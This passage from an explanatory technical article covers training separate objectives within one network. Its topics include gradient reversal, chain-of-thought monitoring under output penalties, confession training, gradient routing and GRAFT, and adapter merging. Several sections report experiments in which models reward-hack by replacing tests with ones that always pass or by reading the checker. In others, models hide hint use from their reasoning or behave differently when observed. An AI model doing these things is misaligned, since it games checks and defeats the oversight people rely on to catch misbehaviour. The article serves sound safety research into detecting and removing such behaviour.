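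With a permanent stop-gradient, only the value loss updates the value head, and only the policy loss updates everything else. As in the small network, the policy loss can still affect the value head by changing its input. The policy loss also uses the value head's predictions. Garcin and colleagues found that even a value network that shares no parameters with the policy biases the policy's updates in ways that make the value network's training easier. This influences which experience the agent collects.

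### Training a head and the layers beneath it in opposite directions

Objectives in one network can also directly oppose each other. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer, which sits between the shared layers and a head. It passes values forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by a negative constant, −λ, on the way back. The head trains to lower its loss, while the reversed gradient trains the shared layers to raise it.

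*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) uses separate losses to transfer skills between kinds of data, or domains. One head learns from labelled reviews of, say, books to predict whether a product review is positive. A second head predicts whether a review is about books or kitchen appliances. Gradient reversal trains the shared layers to make the second prediction difficult, so that the sentiment head relies on features common to both kinds of review. The shared layers' gradient is the gradient of the sentiment loss minus λ times the gradient of the domain loss.

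Suppose a signal is 1 for books and −1 for appliances. The shared layers multiply it by *u*, and the domain head multiplies the result by *v*. The head should recover the signal, so the loss is ½(*uv* − 1)². With *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.5, the loss is 0.125, and its gradients are −0.5 for *v* and −0.25 for *u*. With a step size of 0.1, the head's step raises *v* to 0.55, which by itself lowers the loss to 0.101. The shared layers take a reversed step that lowers *u* to 0.975, which by itself raises the loss to 0.131.

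Each head here trains on its own loss, and the shared layers train on a combination that includes the domain head's loss with the opposite sign. Although the losses are opposed, the shared layers need not learn a goal of concealing anything.

The benefits on real reviews were modest. The method was more accurate than an ordinary network on nine of 12 pairs of product types, less accurate on two and equal on one. Eight of the nine gains were half a percentage point or less, and the largest was 2.2 points, for the transfer from DVDs to electronics. Developers still use the technique. In *Investigation of generalization to unseen audio generation models* (2026), for example, a classifier tries to identify which model generated a sound, and gradient reversal trains the layers below to make this harder.

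Opposed training may not converge. In the example with *u* and *v*, if both parameters are updated in very small steps with λ = 1, *u*² + *v*² stays constant, so the pair moves in a circle. The signal disappears when *u* reaches zero, but *u* then becomes negative, and the domain head's training makes *v* negative too, which recovers the signal.

The reversed gradient also tends to have the wrong strength, pushing the shared layers least when the domain information is easiest to read. If *v* is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the domain head reads the signal more accurately, but the gradient for *u* shrinks from 0.25 to 0.09 in size. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) suggests this weaker gradient may be why gradient reversal worked less well in its experiments on language models than alternating between training the classifier and training the model.

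## Separate rewards for the reasoning and the answer of one model

Many language models now write out their reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer may want to reward or penalise only the answer. Separate heads give each loss at least some parameters of its own, but a model's reasoning and answer come from the same layers and the same next-token head.

The usual motive for separate rewards is monitoring, in which a second language model reads the reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour, such as cheating on a test. Reasoning often contains information that the answer lacks. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined open-weight models that had received misleading hints. In 55.4 percent of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence, the answer did not.

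If developers penalise a model's reasoning for revealing misbehaviour, the model may keep misbehaving but stop revealing it there. OpenAI therefore proposed training only against monitors that don't see the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) showed that such training can change the reasoning too.

### Two terms in the policy gradient

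Call the question *q*, the reasoning *c* and the answer *o*, and suppose the reward *R* depends only on the answer. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward by following its gradient, known as the policy gradient:

gradient = average of R(o) × (∇ log P(c | q) + ∇ log P(o | c, q))

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The first term in the brackets makes the reasoning more likely, and the second makes the answer more likely given that reasoning. The reward multiplies both terms, although it is not computed from *c*. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) score each attempt relative to the average, as Zhu and colleagues did, and multiply the term for every token in both the reasoning and the answer by that score.

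Drori and colleagues derive two kinds of spillover from this. Parametric spillover comes from the answer term, which changes parameters that also produce the reasoning. Conditional spillover comes from the reasoning term, which reinforces any reasoning that tends to precede high-scoring answers.

Suppose a model answers questions correctly by using a hint, and its reasoning mentions the hint half the time. The answer mentions the hint 80 percent of the time if the reasoning did, and 20 percent of the time otherwise. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus 1 if the answer mentions the hint. The average reward is then 0.2 when the reasoning mentions the hint and 0.8 when it doesn't.

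Suppose a single parameter *s* adds equally to the log-odds that the model mentions the hint in the reasoning and in the answer. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of a mention divided by the probability of no mention.) As *s* rises, the probability of a mention in the reasoning increases at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each such mention lowers expected reward by 0.6, so the reasoning contributes −0.15 to the gradient. The probability of a mention in the answer increases at a rate of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and each such mention lowers expected reward by 1, so the answer contributes −0.16. After one training step of size 1, *s* has fallen by 0.31, and the reasoning mentions the hint 42 percent of the time instead of 50.

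### Penalising the answer and measuring the reasoning

Drori and colleagues tested this on Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, averaging ten runs for each arrangement. The training reward was the sum of a reward for solving the task and a penalty for some property of the answer. They measured the same property in the reasoning but did not penalize it there.

- In a terminal environment, Qwen3-8B had to submit the solution to a puzzle. The expected solution was random, so the model could find it reliably only by reading the program that checked it. The penalty applied to the word "verifier" in one version and to any talk of reading the checking program in another. The model still submitted the right solution nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned reading the program less often.
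- In a mathematics task, a 14-billion-parameter model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial. The penalty applied to answers that contained the fully expanded derivative, which then disappeared from the reasoning as well.
- In a question-answering task, Qwen3-4B received questions with a hint that contained the randomly chosen right answer. The penalty applied to mentioning the hint. The model went on taking its answers from the hint, but its reasoning mentioned it much less often.

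The mathematics task differs from the others. One of the researchers agreed, in the comments on *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, a summary of the paper, that the reasoning in this task does not hide anything. The unwanted behaviour was writing out the expanded derivative, and the model stopped doing that. The result is still spillover, because it shows that a penalty on the answer can change how a model solves a problem.

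Drori and colleagues proposed a remedy for each kind of spillover. To prevent parametric spillover, they use one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer, which they call "mind and face". To prevent conditional spillover, they remove the penalty from the reasoning term, so that only the task reward reinforces the reasoning. They call this reward targeting. The table shows the effect of each remedy in the example above. With two models, each has its own copy of *s*, and the table gives the gradient for the reasoning model's copy.

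| Arrangement | Through the answer term | Through the reasoning term | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model, ordinary training | −0.16 | −0.15 | −0.31 |
| Two models | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| One model, reward targeting | −0.16 | 0 | −0.16 |
| Two models, reward targeting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Combining the two remedies worked in two of the three environments. In the terminal environment, they eliminated the spillover while the training reward stayed high. In the mathematics task, they restored most of the expanded derivatives in the reasoning at the same training reward. In the question-answering task, the reasoning mentioned the hint about as often as it did without a penalty, but the training reward fell close to zero. Each remedy alone also preserved the mentions and lowered the reward. The training reward combines two parts, so a value near zero could mean that the model rarely answered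 correctly, or that it answered correctly but often incurred the penalty.

A follow-up experiment by other researchers tested whether the effect carries over to tasks outside the training set. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information, such as a grader's scores. Training rewarded the models for choosing the answer that the leak pointed to, despite instructions to ignore the leak, and penalised them for admitting this in the summary after the reasoning. Each run trained on three such tasks and ordinary exam questions, and left out a fourth task. On the omitted task, and on medical questions in which the user held a dangerous false belief, the models often gave the favoured answer while their reasoning mentioned the leak or the user's belief less. The researchers published the clearest of four runs, so the typical effect is probably smaller.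 The tasks also don't require written reasoning, which probably makes it easier for the answer to differ from what the reasoning supports.

### Flawed rewards and rewards on the reasoning

A reward on the answer can also change the answer without changing the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt trained three models on three tasks, once with a reward that matched the instructions and once with a flawed reward. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the flawed reward rewarded only answers that exceeded it. Models trained on flawed rewards produced the rewarded behaviour in 87 percent of cases on average, compared with 5 percent for models trained on the matching rewards. Yet their reasoning mostly discussed the task as the instructions stated it, and a monitor reading it flagged only 18 percent of the cases.

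This is compatible with the policy gradient. In the hint example, conditional spillover depends on the gap between 80 and 20 percent, and it would be zero if the answer were equally likely to mention the hint whatever the reasoning contained. Similarly, reasoning about a word limit may have had little effect on whether the answer exceeded it. If so, the reward would not have pushed the content of the reasoning in any consistent direction.

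Yan and Hewitt's remedy changes the input instead of the gradient. A language model looks at attempts that earned different rewards and describes what the reward seems to favour, and the developers add this description to the prompt. The reasoning then discusses the actual reward. On average, this improved two measures of a monitor's performance by 24 and 42 percentage points.

Developers can also reward the reasoning separately from the answer. In *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect on monitoring depends on whether the two rewards conflict. They conflict when reasoning that scores well cannot describe the computation needed for a high-scoring answer. A reward for writing the reasoning in capital letters does not conflict with a reward for passing software tests, because a model can describe any method in capitals.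 In a coding environment and a coin-flip tracking environment, monitors did much worse after training on conflicting rewards but not after training on compatible ones. Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimise. This conflict concerns what the text can contain, so it differs from a gradient conflict between two losses on shared layers.

A reward on the reasoning can improve the answers. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for reasoning that helps predict the answer. The reward is the logarithm of the answer's probability given its own reasoning, minus the logarithm of its average probability given the reasoning from each of the 16 attempts at the same question. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the extra reward is log 4, about 1.39, before rescaling. In one test, a flawed task reward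 accepted any negative number as the answer to a mathematics problem, and a monitor penalised reasoning that showed signs of exploiting this. With the extra reward, the model exploited the flaw less and its reasoning became easier to monitor. The extra reward makes the reasoning and the answer depend on each other more, which is the opposite of giving them separate objectives.

These experiments use small environments in which spillover is easy to provoke. OpenAI reported in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had mistakenly scored the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear reduction in how well monitors could read the reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still aims to avoid scoring the reasoning because it expects that doing so enough would cause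 damage.

### Rewarding a confession after the answer

Another approach adds an output after the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report, on request, whether its answer followed the instructions. A judge model scores this confession for honesty alone, and the score never counts towards the answer's reward. The model is therefore rewarded for honestly admitting that it cheated, without losing any reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke the instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases on average.

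This design removes conditional spillover from the confession to the answer, because the policy gradient does not use the confession's score to reinforce the answer. If it did, training would favour answers that are easy to report on. The same weights still produce both outputs, so parametric spillover remains possible.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why the two rewards might lead to different behaviour in one model. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10 percent of the time, while a trick fools the judge 50 percent of the time, so the trick gets more reward on average. A false confession might also fool its judge 50 percent of the time, but the model can easily show how the trick worked, and an honest confession gets more reward as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

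OpenAI tested this by training the answers and the confessions against the same weak judge, on writing tasks with a set number of words per sentence. The answers scored higher with the weak judge but lower with a stronger one. The confessions became more accurate, and eventually reported nearly every failure to follow the instructions.

It is unclear whether the confession reward affected the answers. In the weak-judge experiment, OpenAI did not repeat the training without confessions, so the weak judge alone could explain why the answers got worse. OpenAI did train a control model without confessions for its main experiment, but the announcement doesn't compare the two models' answers. In an independent reproduction with Qwen3-8B, the share of answers with the right word counts rose from 5 to 10 percent during training. That is an increase from about three to six answers out of 64, which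 could be chance, and this experiment had no control either.

Training also seems to have had a modest effect on the confessions themselves. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well beforehand. Barak and colleagues found that training changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the confession more often listed the misbehaviour as a failure to meet an objective. The exception was a test for deliberately poor performance, where scores appeared to get worse, mostly because of borderline cases.

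Spillover can also go from the answer to the later output. Anthropic researchers trained a marked block of a model's output only to be honest, but the block still contained false statements about the same facts that other training had led the model to misstate in its ordinary answers. None of several variants did better than training the model to be more honest in general. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's results, because Anthropic's models were under pressure to state falsehoods, whereas OpenAI's tests mostly provoked bad answers without any particular pressure to lie about them afterwards.

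### Separate weights under a shared reward

Developers can train a second output without changing the answer by putting that output in its own parameters. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) train a LoRA adapter to review a model's answers. The adapter is off while the model writes its answer and on while it writes the review, so training the adapter cannot change the answer.

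They tested this on a version of the language model Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward and to deny doing so. With the adapter, the model identified 96.6 percent of the answers that exploited a flaw and cleared 95.3 percent of the others. Without it, the model never admitted to exploiting one. The original Llama model identified 46.1 percent when given the same answers. In a stricter separation, the adapter also stayed off while the model processed the question and answer before the review, which lowered overall accuracy from 96 percent to between 85 and 87 percent.

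The adapter's training never updates the model that writes the answers, so the answer influences the review but not the other way round. In the mind-and-face arrangement, both models train on the same reward. The reasoning model's weights no longer change when the answer model learns to avoid the penalty, but the reward still reinforces reasoning that leads the answer model to well-scored answers. In an earlier experiment by the same group, penalising the word "detector" in the answers could remove it from the reasoning too. Using two models sometimes kept the word in the reasoning, but the results varied widely between runs.

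In the hint example, the reasoning model's gradient is still −0.15 when the answer comes from a second model. If the reasoning model eventually stops mentioning the hint, the share of answers that mention it falls from 50 to 20 percent, even if the answer model's weights stay the same. Separate weights therefore remove parametric spillover but not conditional spillover. Two models trained on a shared reward still affect each other's behavior, and so do separately built services if their developers train them together on a joint reward.

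## Choosing which parameters each training example may change

Developers can also train one network on a single loss and use a label on each example to determine which parameters that example may change. This method is called gradient masking or gradient routing.

### Masking the gradient of one example

The network processes a labelled example with all its parts active, and backpropagation computes the gradient. Before the update, the training software sets the gradient to zero for every parameter that the label doesn't allow to change. In the small network with *u* = 2 and *a* = 3, an example whose label allows only *a* to change moves *a* to 2.96 and leaves *u* at 2. A later example with a different label can still change *u*, which would be impossible if *u* were frozen.

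Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, gave the general form. They add one more factor to backpropagation for each connection and each example. A factor of 1 gives ordinary training and a factor of 0 blocks the gradient. Their code replaces a layer's output *h* with:

m × h + (1 − m) × stop-gradient(h)

The two terms always add up to *h*, so the prediction doesn't depend on *m*. Only the fraction *m* of the gradient gets through.

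The first experiment used a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs the pictures. Digits 0 to 4 could send gradients only through the top 16 numbers, and digits 5 to 9 only through the bottom 16. A penalty also favoured small values for the 32 numbers. To check the split, a second decoder was trained on the bottom 16 numbers alone. It reconstructed 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

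### Examples without labels

Most datasets are not fully labelled. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 28 million parameters on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. They added extra neurons, masked gradients so that selected words in the labelled forest stories mainly changed those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, this method reduced the model's ability to predict forest stories more than leaving the labelled stories out of training did, but it also raised the loss on all other stories.

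The proposed explanation, called absorption, is that labelled stories build features for forests in the extra neurons. Those neurons are also active on unlabelled forest stories, where they already reduce the error, so the remaining gradient does less to build the same features in the rest of the network. A comparison with a design that runs only one of two experts on each story supports this. In that design, the unlabelled forest stories trained the expert that the developers kept, and deleting the other expert helped only when every forest story had a label.

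*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) masks the gradients of parameters instead of the gradients of activations, which Cloud and colleagues had masked earlier. Suppose a signal passes through three parameters in order, *t*, *u* and *a*, and the developers want an example to change *t*, which belongs to the removable part, but not *u* or *a*. Under the earlier method, a stop-gradient on the output of *u* protects *u*, but it also blocks the gradient to *t* and still lets *a* change. Shilov and colleagues compute all the gradients normally and then set those of *u* and *a* to zero, so *t* gets its full gradient and *u* and *a* don't change.

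The training examples fall into three groups. Examples labelled for removal change only the removable parameters. Examples labelled for keeping run with the removable parameters set to zero, and change only the kept parameters. Unlabelled examples run through the whole network and change all the parameters.

The main test used a model with 64 million parameters, trained on stories in English and Spanish, and aimed to remove the Spanish. In each layer, one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units were reserved for Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label and could change every parameter. With the Spanish parameters deleted, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, 0.7 percent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the kept parameters. Leakage stayed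 at or below 2 percent with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models.

The gradients were less clearly separated. With all masks off, Spanish text changed the Spanish parameters much more than English text did, but both languages changed the kept parameters by similar amounts. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of these updates matters as well as their size, but they did not measure direction. Their largest model had 254 million parameters, far fewer than current systems have.

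Developers can also make the separation partial on purpose. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add one small module per subject, such as virology or nuclear physics, to each feed-forward network. A virology text always changes the virology module, but changes the shared core only with a set probability, which was 0.5 in their experiments on real data. Raising the probability makes the model better at virology but weakens the separation. On general text they sometimes switch on a random module, so the core learns to work whichever modules are present. Training uses the ordinary next-token loss throughout. In a test on children's stories, the model with the matching module on matched, on average, the loss on a separated topic of an ordinary training run 95% of the way through, compared with 96% for models trained on filtered data. The researchers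 also found that combining the modules did not lower performance, whereas summing adapters trained alone lowered it in every subject.

### GRAFT: two adapters under one flawed reward

A model trained on a flawed reward may learn to exploit the flaw, which is called reward hacking. If developers penalise the answers that a monitor flags, the model may instead learn the hacks that the monitor misses. Cloud and colleagues had already seen this in a simulated grid. They penalised an agent for reaching the wrong kind of square, but only when the training process could observe it. The agent learned to avoid those squares when observed and to seek them out otherwise.

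Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use the monitor to choose parameters and leave the reward alone. Their method, GRAFT, freezes a language model and adds two adapters of equal size to every feed-forward network. One adapter stays in the finished model (the kept adapter), and the developers delete the other after training (the removable adapter). Each training step works as follows:

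1. With both adapters on, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and the flawed reward scores them.
2. The monitor flags the answers in which it detects a hack.
3. Each answer gets a relative score, which is its reward minus the average reward of the unflagged answers in its group, divided by the spread of the group's rewards.
4. Unflagged answers change both adapters. Flagged answers change only the removable adapter, with twice the usual gradient.
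5. On separate "anchor" tasks, the model answers with the kept adapter alone, and only that adapter changes.

The table shows steps 3 and 4 for a group of four answers, without the division by the spread. A positive entry means the adapter learns to make that answer more likely.

| Answer | Reward | Relative score | Effect on kept adapter | Effect on removable adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
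| Honest and correct | 1 | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Honest and wrong | 0 | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Hack, not flagged | 1 | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Hack, flagged | 1 | +0.33 | 0 | +0.67 |

The unflagged hack reinforces the kept adapter exactly as the honest answer does, so masking alone does nothing about hacks that the monitor misses.

Step 3 averages only the unflagged answers so that the scores reaching the kept adapter add up to zero. With the usual average over all four answers, 0.75, they would add up to −0.25, and the kept adapter would on balance learn to make its own answers less likely. The doubling in step 4 makes up for the missing half of the update. Without it, the whole model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than other hacks, and the monitor would in effect be part of the reward again. The standard optimizer rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its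 gradients, which would cancel part of these adjustments, so Ward and colleagues base the rescaling on the unmasked gradients.

### What GRAFT did to reward hacking

The main reinforcement learning experiment used Qwen3-8B, which had to combine given numbers into a target number and return both its solution and code to test it. The reward checked only that the solution passed the returned test, so the model could replace the test with one that always passes, remove the rule that each number may appear only once, or substitute an easier problem. The monitor detected only the always-passing tests.

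Before reinforcement learning, the model hacked in 4.7 percent of its answers. With a penalty on flagged answers, it stopped using always-passing tests but removed the rule in about 26 percent of answers. With GRAFT and both adapters on, it used always-passing tests in up to 38 percent. Deleting the removable adapter reduced the total hack rate to 1.6 percent, averaged over eight runs, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems honestly than it had before reinforcement learning.

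To isolate the effect of masking, Ward and colleagues let every answer change both adapters and still deleted one at the end. The model solved as many problems as it did with GRAFT but hacked in about 22 percent of answers. Deleting one adapter therefore does not remove the hacking unless the mask has first concentrated it in that adapter.

When only half of the questions allowed hacks, encouraging hacking with an instruction during training, then removing the instruction, worked as well as masking with GRAFT.

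For a larger test, they trained Qwen3-32B on records of agents solving programming tasks, using a prediction loss as the shared objective instead of a reward. Half of the records contained hacks, and a fifth of those were labelled. Labelled hacks changed only the removable adapter, a random 1 percent of the other records served as anchors, and the rest changed both adapters. The models were then tested on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told them to look for hacks. The GRAFT model hacked in none of the tasks, and the model trained without masking hacked in roughly 80 percent. The untrained model and a model trained only on honest records each hacked in about 30 percent.

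GRAFT therefore removed some of the frozen model's tendency to hack, and Ward and colleagues note that ignoring such an instruction may not be desirable. Without the prompt, nearly every method had a hack rate below about 5 percent, and the version without masking solved more tasks than GRAFT. Each method had a single run.

Ward and colleagues offer three explanations for why the kept adapter learns so little from unflagged hacks:

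- A model that already earns the reward through flagged hacks gains nothing by trying others, so few unflagged hacks occur. This happened with Qwen3-8B, which never took up the hacks that the monitor could not detect.
- The removable adapter may already make the unflagged hacks likely, which leaves a smaller gradient for the kept adapter.
- The removable adapter may absorb the updates, as in the forest stories.

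The Qwen3-8B result provides little evidence about absorption, because the unflagged hacks that would have to be absorbed rarely occurred. Exploratory tests on small tasks also did not show the strong separation of gradient sizes that Shilov and colleagues reported for the Spanish parameters.

GRAFT can leave a model hacking or fail to teach it the task. On one small arithmetic task, Ward and colleagues swapped the hacks that the monitor could detect with those it could not, and the finished model then hacked about 60 percent of the time. On a sorting task, the model came to hack on every question, which left no honest answers to reinforce, and it didn't learn to sort. All the reinforcement learning tasks required a single answer rather than interaction over several turns. The monitors were simple rules, and Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where a reward penalty fails, so the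 results don't show how often GRAFT would beat a penalty in practice.

### Two low-rank adapters on one matrix

GRAFT's adapters are small feed-forward networks with their own hidden units. Ward and colleagues also tried LoRA adapters, the kind that adds a product *BA* to an existing matrix *W*, and found that they separated the behaviours less well. Their explanation starts from an extreme case in which each adapter is a full matrix:

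output = (W + Δ₁ + Δ₂)x

Only the sum of the matrices affects the output, so the loss has the same gradient for Δ₁ as for Δ₂, whatever values they have. Suppose *x* = 1, *W* = 2, Δ₁ = 0.3, Δ₂ = −0.1 and the target is 3. The output is 2.2, and the squared-error gradient (with the factor ½) is −0.8 for both. A step of 0.1 adds 0.08 to each. Unmasked examples therefore change both adapters equally, and only masked examples train them differently. Deleting one adapter discards half of what honest examples taught and leaves half of what unflagged hacks taught.

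For real LoRA adapters the argument is approximate. *B* starts at zero. If one example has the input *x* and the gradient *g* for the layer's output, the first training step with learning rate η turns adapter *i*'s product into:

BᵢAᵢ = −η g (Aᵢx)ᵀAᵢ

This is a special case of the formula in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024). *LoRA-GA²* (2026) describes it as a compression of the gradient for the full matrix. Given a new input *x′*, both adapters now push the output in the same direction, −*g*, and differ only in strength, which depends on the dot product of *Aᵢx* and *Aᵢx′*. If *A₁* and *A₂* start with random entries, these dot products are the same on average for both adapters and differ less as the rank grows, so the two adapters start out learning much the same response.

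An adapter with its own hidden units can avoid this. Suppose each adapter has one hidden unit that outputs zero for negative values, and the first unit computes *x* while the second computes −*x*. For an input of 1, the hidden values are 1 and 0, so an unmasked example changes the first adapter's output weight and leaves the second adapter unchanged. For an input of −1, the reverse happens. Separate hidden units don't guarantee separation, though. With many randomly initialised units in both adapters, the first step again produces similar responses, and any separation has to develop as the hidden units change.

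LoRA adapters can also separate to some extent if they start out different. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* trained two adapters on programming tasks without masks, after using pairs of honest and cheating solutions to initialize them in opposite directions. The trained model cheated in 52.9 percent of its answers, and in 19.5 percent after the adapter that had started closer to cheating was switched off. These figures are rough because each test covered only 32 questions and training lasted only 30 steps.

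### Whether the two adapters have different objectives

It is tempting to describe GRAFT's adapters as having opposite objectives, one for honest work and one for cheating. The training signals are much more alike than that. If *U* is the loss on unflagged answers, *F* on flagged answers and *P* on anchor tasks, the adapters follow the gradients of:

- kept adapter: U + P
- removable adapter: U + 2F

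The same reward scores the answers in *U* and *F*. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, the anchor tasks were other programming problems that did not allow hacks. On six small tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, the anchors were those same tasks with a penalty for flagged answers, so the kept adapter received a partly different reward.

The two sums are different objectives in the loose sense that they use different data. They are not separate in the strict sense, because *U* changes both adapters. In the Qwen3-32B run, about 89 percent of the records changed both. *U* also depends on the combined output, so changing one adapter's output changes the other's gradient. The experts in an ordinary language model also lack separate objectives in the strict sense.

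Training alongside the other adapter can even make the kept adapter worse when used alone. Suppose the frozen model outputs 0 and the adapters add *r* (kept) and *f* (removable). Unflagged examples have a target of 1 and flagged examples a target of 3. Under squared error, the sum *r* + *f* settles at 2. The unflagged examples then keep pushing *r* down, and the doubled flagged examples keep pushing *f* up by the same amount, without end. Deleting *f* leaves *r* far below 1. Anchor examples, which train *r* to output 1 without *f*, stop the drift. If they count ten times as much as the unflagged examples, *r* settles at 0.87.

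The example is harsher than real training, because you can't tell from its inputs which kind of training example they belong to. But GRAFT without anchors did lose nearly all its performance on two of the six small tasks, although removing the anchors made no significant difference on the number puzzles.

If every example had a label, Shilov and colleagues' rule would give the kept parameters a fully separate objective. They would change only on English text, with the Spanish parameters set to zero, so nothing the Spanish parameters learned could affect the kept parameters' gradient. The Spanish parameters' gradient would still depend on what the kept parameters compute. In the actual experiment, three quarters of the English text had no label, and this unlabeled text changed both sets of parameters.

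Developers can apply masks to experts too. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds new experts to a pretrained model to hold knowledge of a hazardous subject. Text on that subject changes the new experts but not the original ones, and general text does the reverse. Both kinds of text change the routers, and the other shared layers stay frozen.

| Method | Examples for the removable part change | Unlabelled examples change | Examples for the kept part change |
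| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shilov and colleagues | Removable parameters | Everything | Kept parameters |
| Roland and colleagues | One module, and sometimes the core | The core and all modules | The core, and sometimes a random module |
| Ward and colleagues | Removable adapter | Both adapters | Kept adapter (anchor tasks) |
| Jin, Ma and colleagues | New experts and routers | No such group | Original experts and routers |

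In Jin, Ma and colleagues' method, the new experts do not run on general text, so their outputs cannot influence how the original experts train. The routers still connect the two groups, because hazardous text adjusts the routers' scores, which help decide which original experts process and learn from the next general text.

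## Training experts and adapters separately and joining them afterwards

Gradient masking divides up the updates within one training run. Developers can instead train each part in its own run, against the same frozen model, and join the parts afterwards. Each part then has a strictly separate objective during training, and its inputs stay the same because everything around it is frozen. But the parts may work poorly together once joined, because no run trained them to reduce the loss of the combination.

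### Two adapters that each reach the target alone

Suppose a frozen model outputs 0 for some input, and the right answer is 1 in both task A and task B. Developers train one adapter on each task. Each adapter learns to add 1, and its loss (half the squared error) falls from 0.5 to 0. If the developers then add both adapters to the model, the output is 2, and both tasks have a loss of 0.5, the same as before training.

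If developers train both adapters at once, each adapter gets the gradient of the combined output. When the target is 1, training stops once the two contributions sum to 1, for example when each adapter adds 0.5. The combined output is then correct, but neither adapter gives the correct output alone, so GRAFT needs its anchor tasks.

| Training | Adapter 1 alone | Adapter 2 alone | Both adapters |
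| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Joint | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Averaging the separately trained adapters would also give 1 here. But if adapter 2 responded only to other inputs, adding the adapters would give the right output of 1, and averaging them would give 0.5. The right way to combine two adapters depends on how much the inputs they respond to overlap, and neither training run measures that.

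Separate and joint training agree after the first step. With a step size of 0.1, each separate run moves its adapter's contribution from 0 to 0.1, for a sum of 0.2, and a single weight trained on both losses together also moves to 0.2. After the second step, the separate runs sum to 0.38 and the joint run is at 0.36, because the joint run computed its second gradient at 0.2 and each separate run computed its own at 0.1. The gap grows until the separate runs sum to 2 and the joint run reaches 1. Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P (2026) point out in *Altair-Nidhogg* that the sum of separate updates matches joint training exactly only for a single step on the full dataset.

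### The loss of one task when another update arrives

The same effect appears in a formula for large networks. Let *W* be the frozen weights, Δ₁ the change learned on task A and Δ₂ the change learned on task B. If *L* is the loss on task A, then close to *W*:

L(W + Δ₁ + Δ₂) ≈ L(W + Δ₁) + g · Δ₂ + ½ Δ₂ᵀHΔ₂ + Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂

Here *g* is the gradient of task A's loss at *W*, and *H* is the Hessian, the matrix describing how the gradient changes as the weights move. The second and third terms on the right are the effect that task B's update alone would have on task A. The last term, the cross-term, is the interaction between the two updates.

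In the example, *g* is −1, *H* is 1 and both updates are 1. The second and third terms add up to −0.5, so adapter 2 alone would help task A. The cross-term is +1, which cancels the improvements from both adapters.

*Real-Time Joint Audio-Video Generation by Parallel Adapter Composition* (2026) uses such an expansion to explain why adding two adapters worked in its system. The two adapters changed the output in directions no more aligned than those of two random adapters of the same shape. This suggests that the cross-term is small, but the paper notes that it is not sufficient evidence, because the cross-term also depends on the Hessian.

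Two updates can interact even if they change different weights. Suppose the output is the sum of two weights, both starting at 0. One adapter raises the first weight to 1 and another raises the second to 1, so joining both adapters makes the output 2.

Interference also depends on which inputs an adapter responds to. A second LoRA adapter changes the first task's output by *B₂A₂h*, where *h* is an input from the first task, so *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) proposes making *A₂h* small. It can be exactly zero for all of the first task's inputs only if they leave some directions unused, and inputs from many examples may use nearly all of them. The method therefore fixes *A₂* before training to make *A₂h* as small as possible, and trains only *B₂*. This requires a sample of the first task's data, so the second adapter is not completely independent of the first.

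*AdaRank* (2025) splits one task's update into components and estimates how each would change a merged model's loss. In this estimate, the gradient term is proportional to the component's size and the Hessian term to the square of its size. Shrinking an update therefore reduces the harm from curvature faster than it reduces the benefit from the gradient, which is also a reason to scale updates down before adding them.

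### How much of the gain survives a merge

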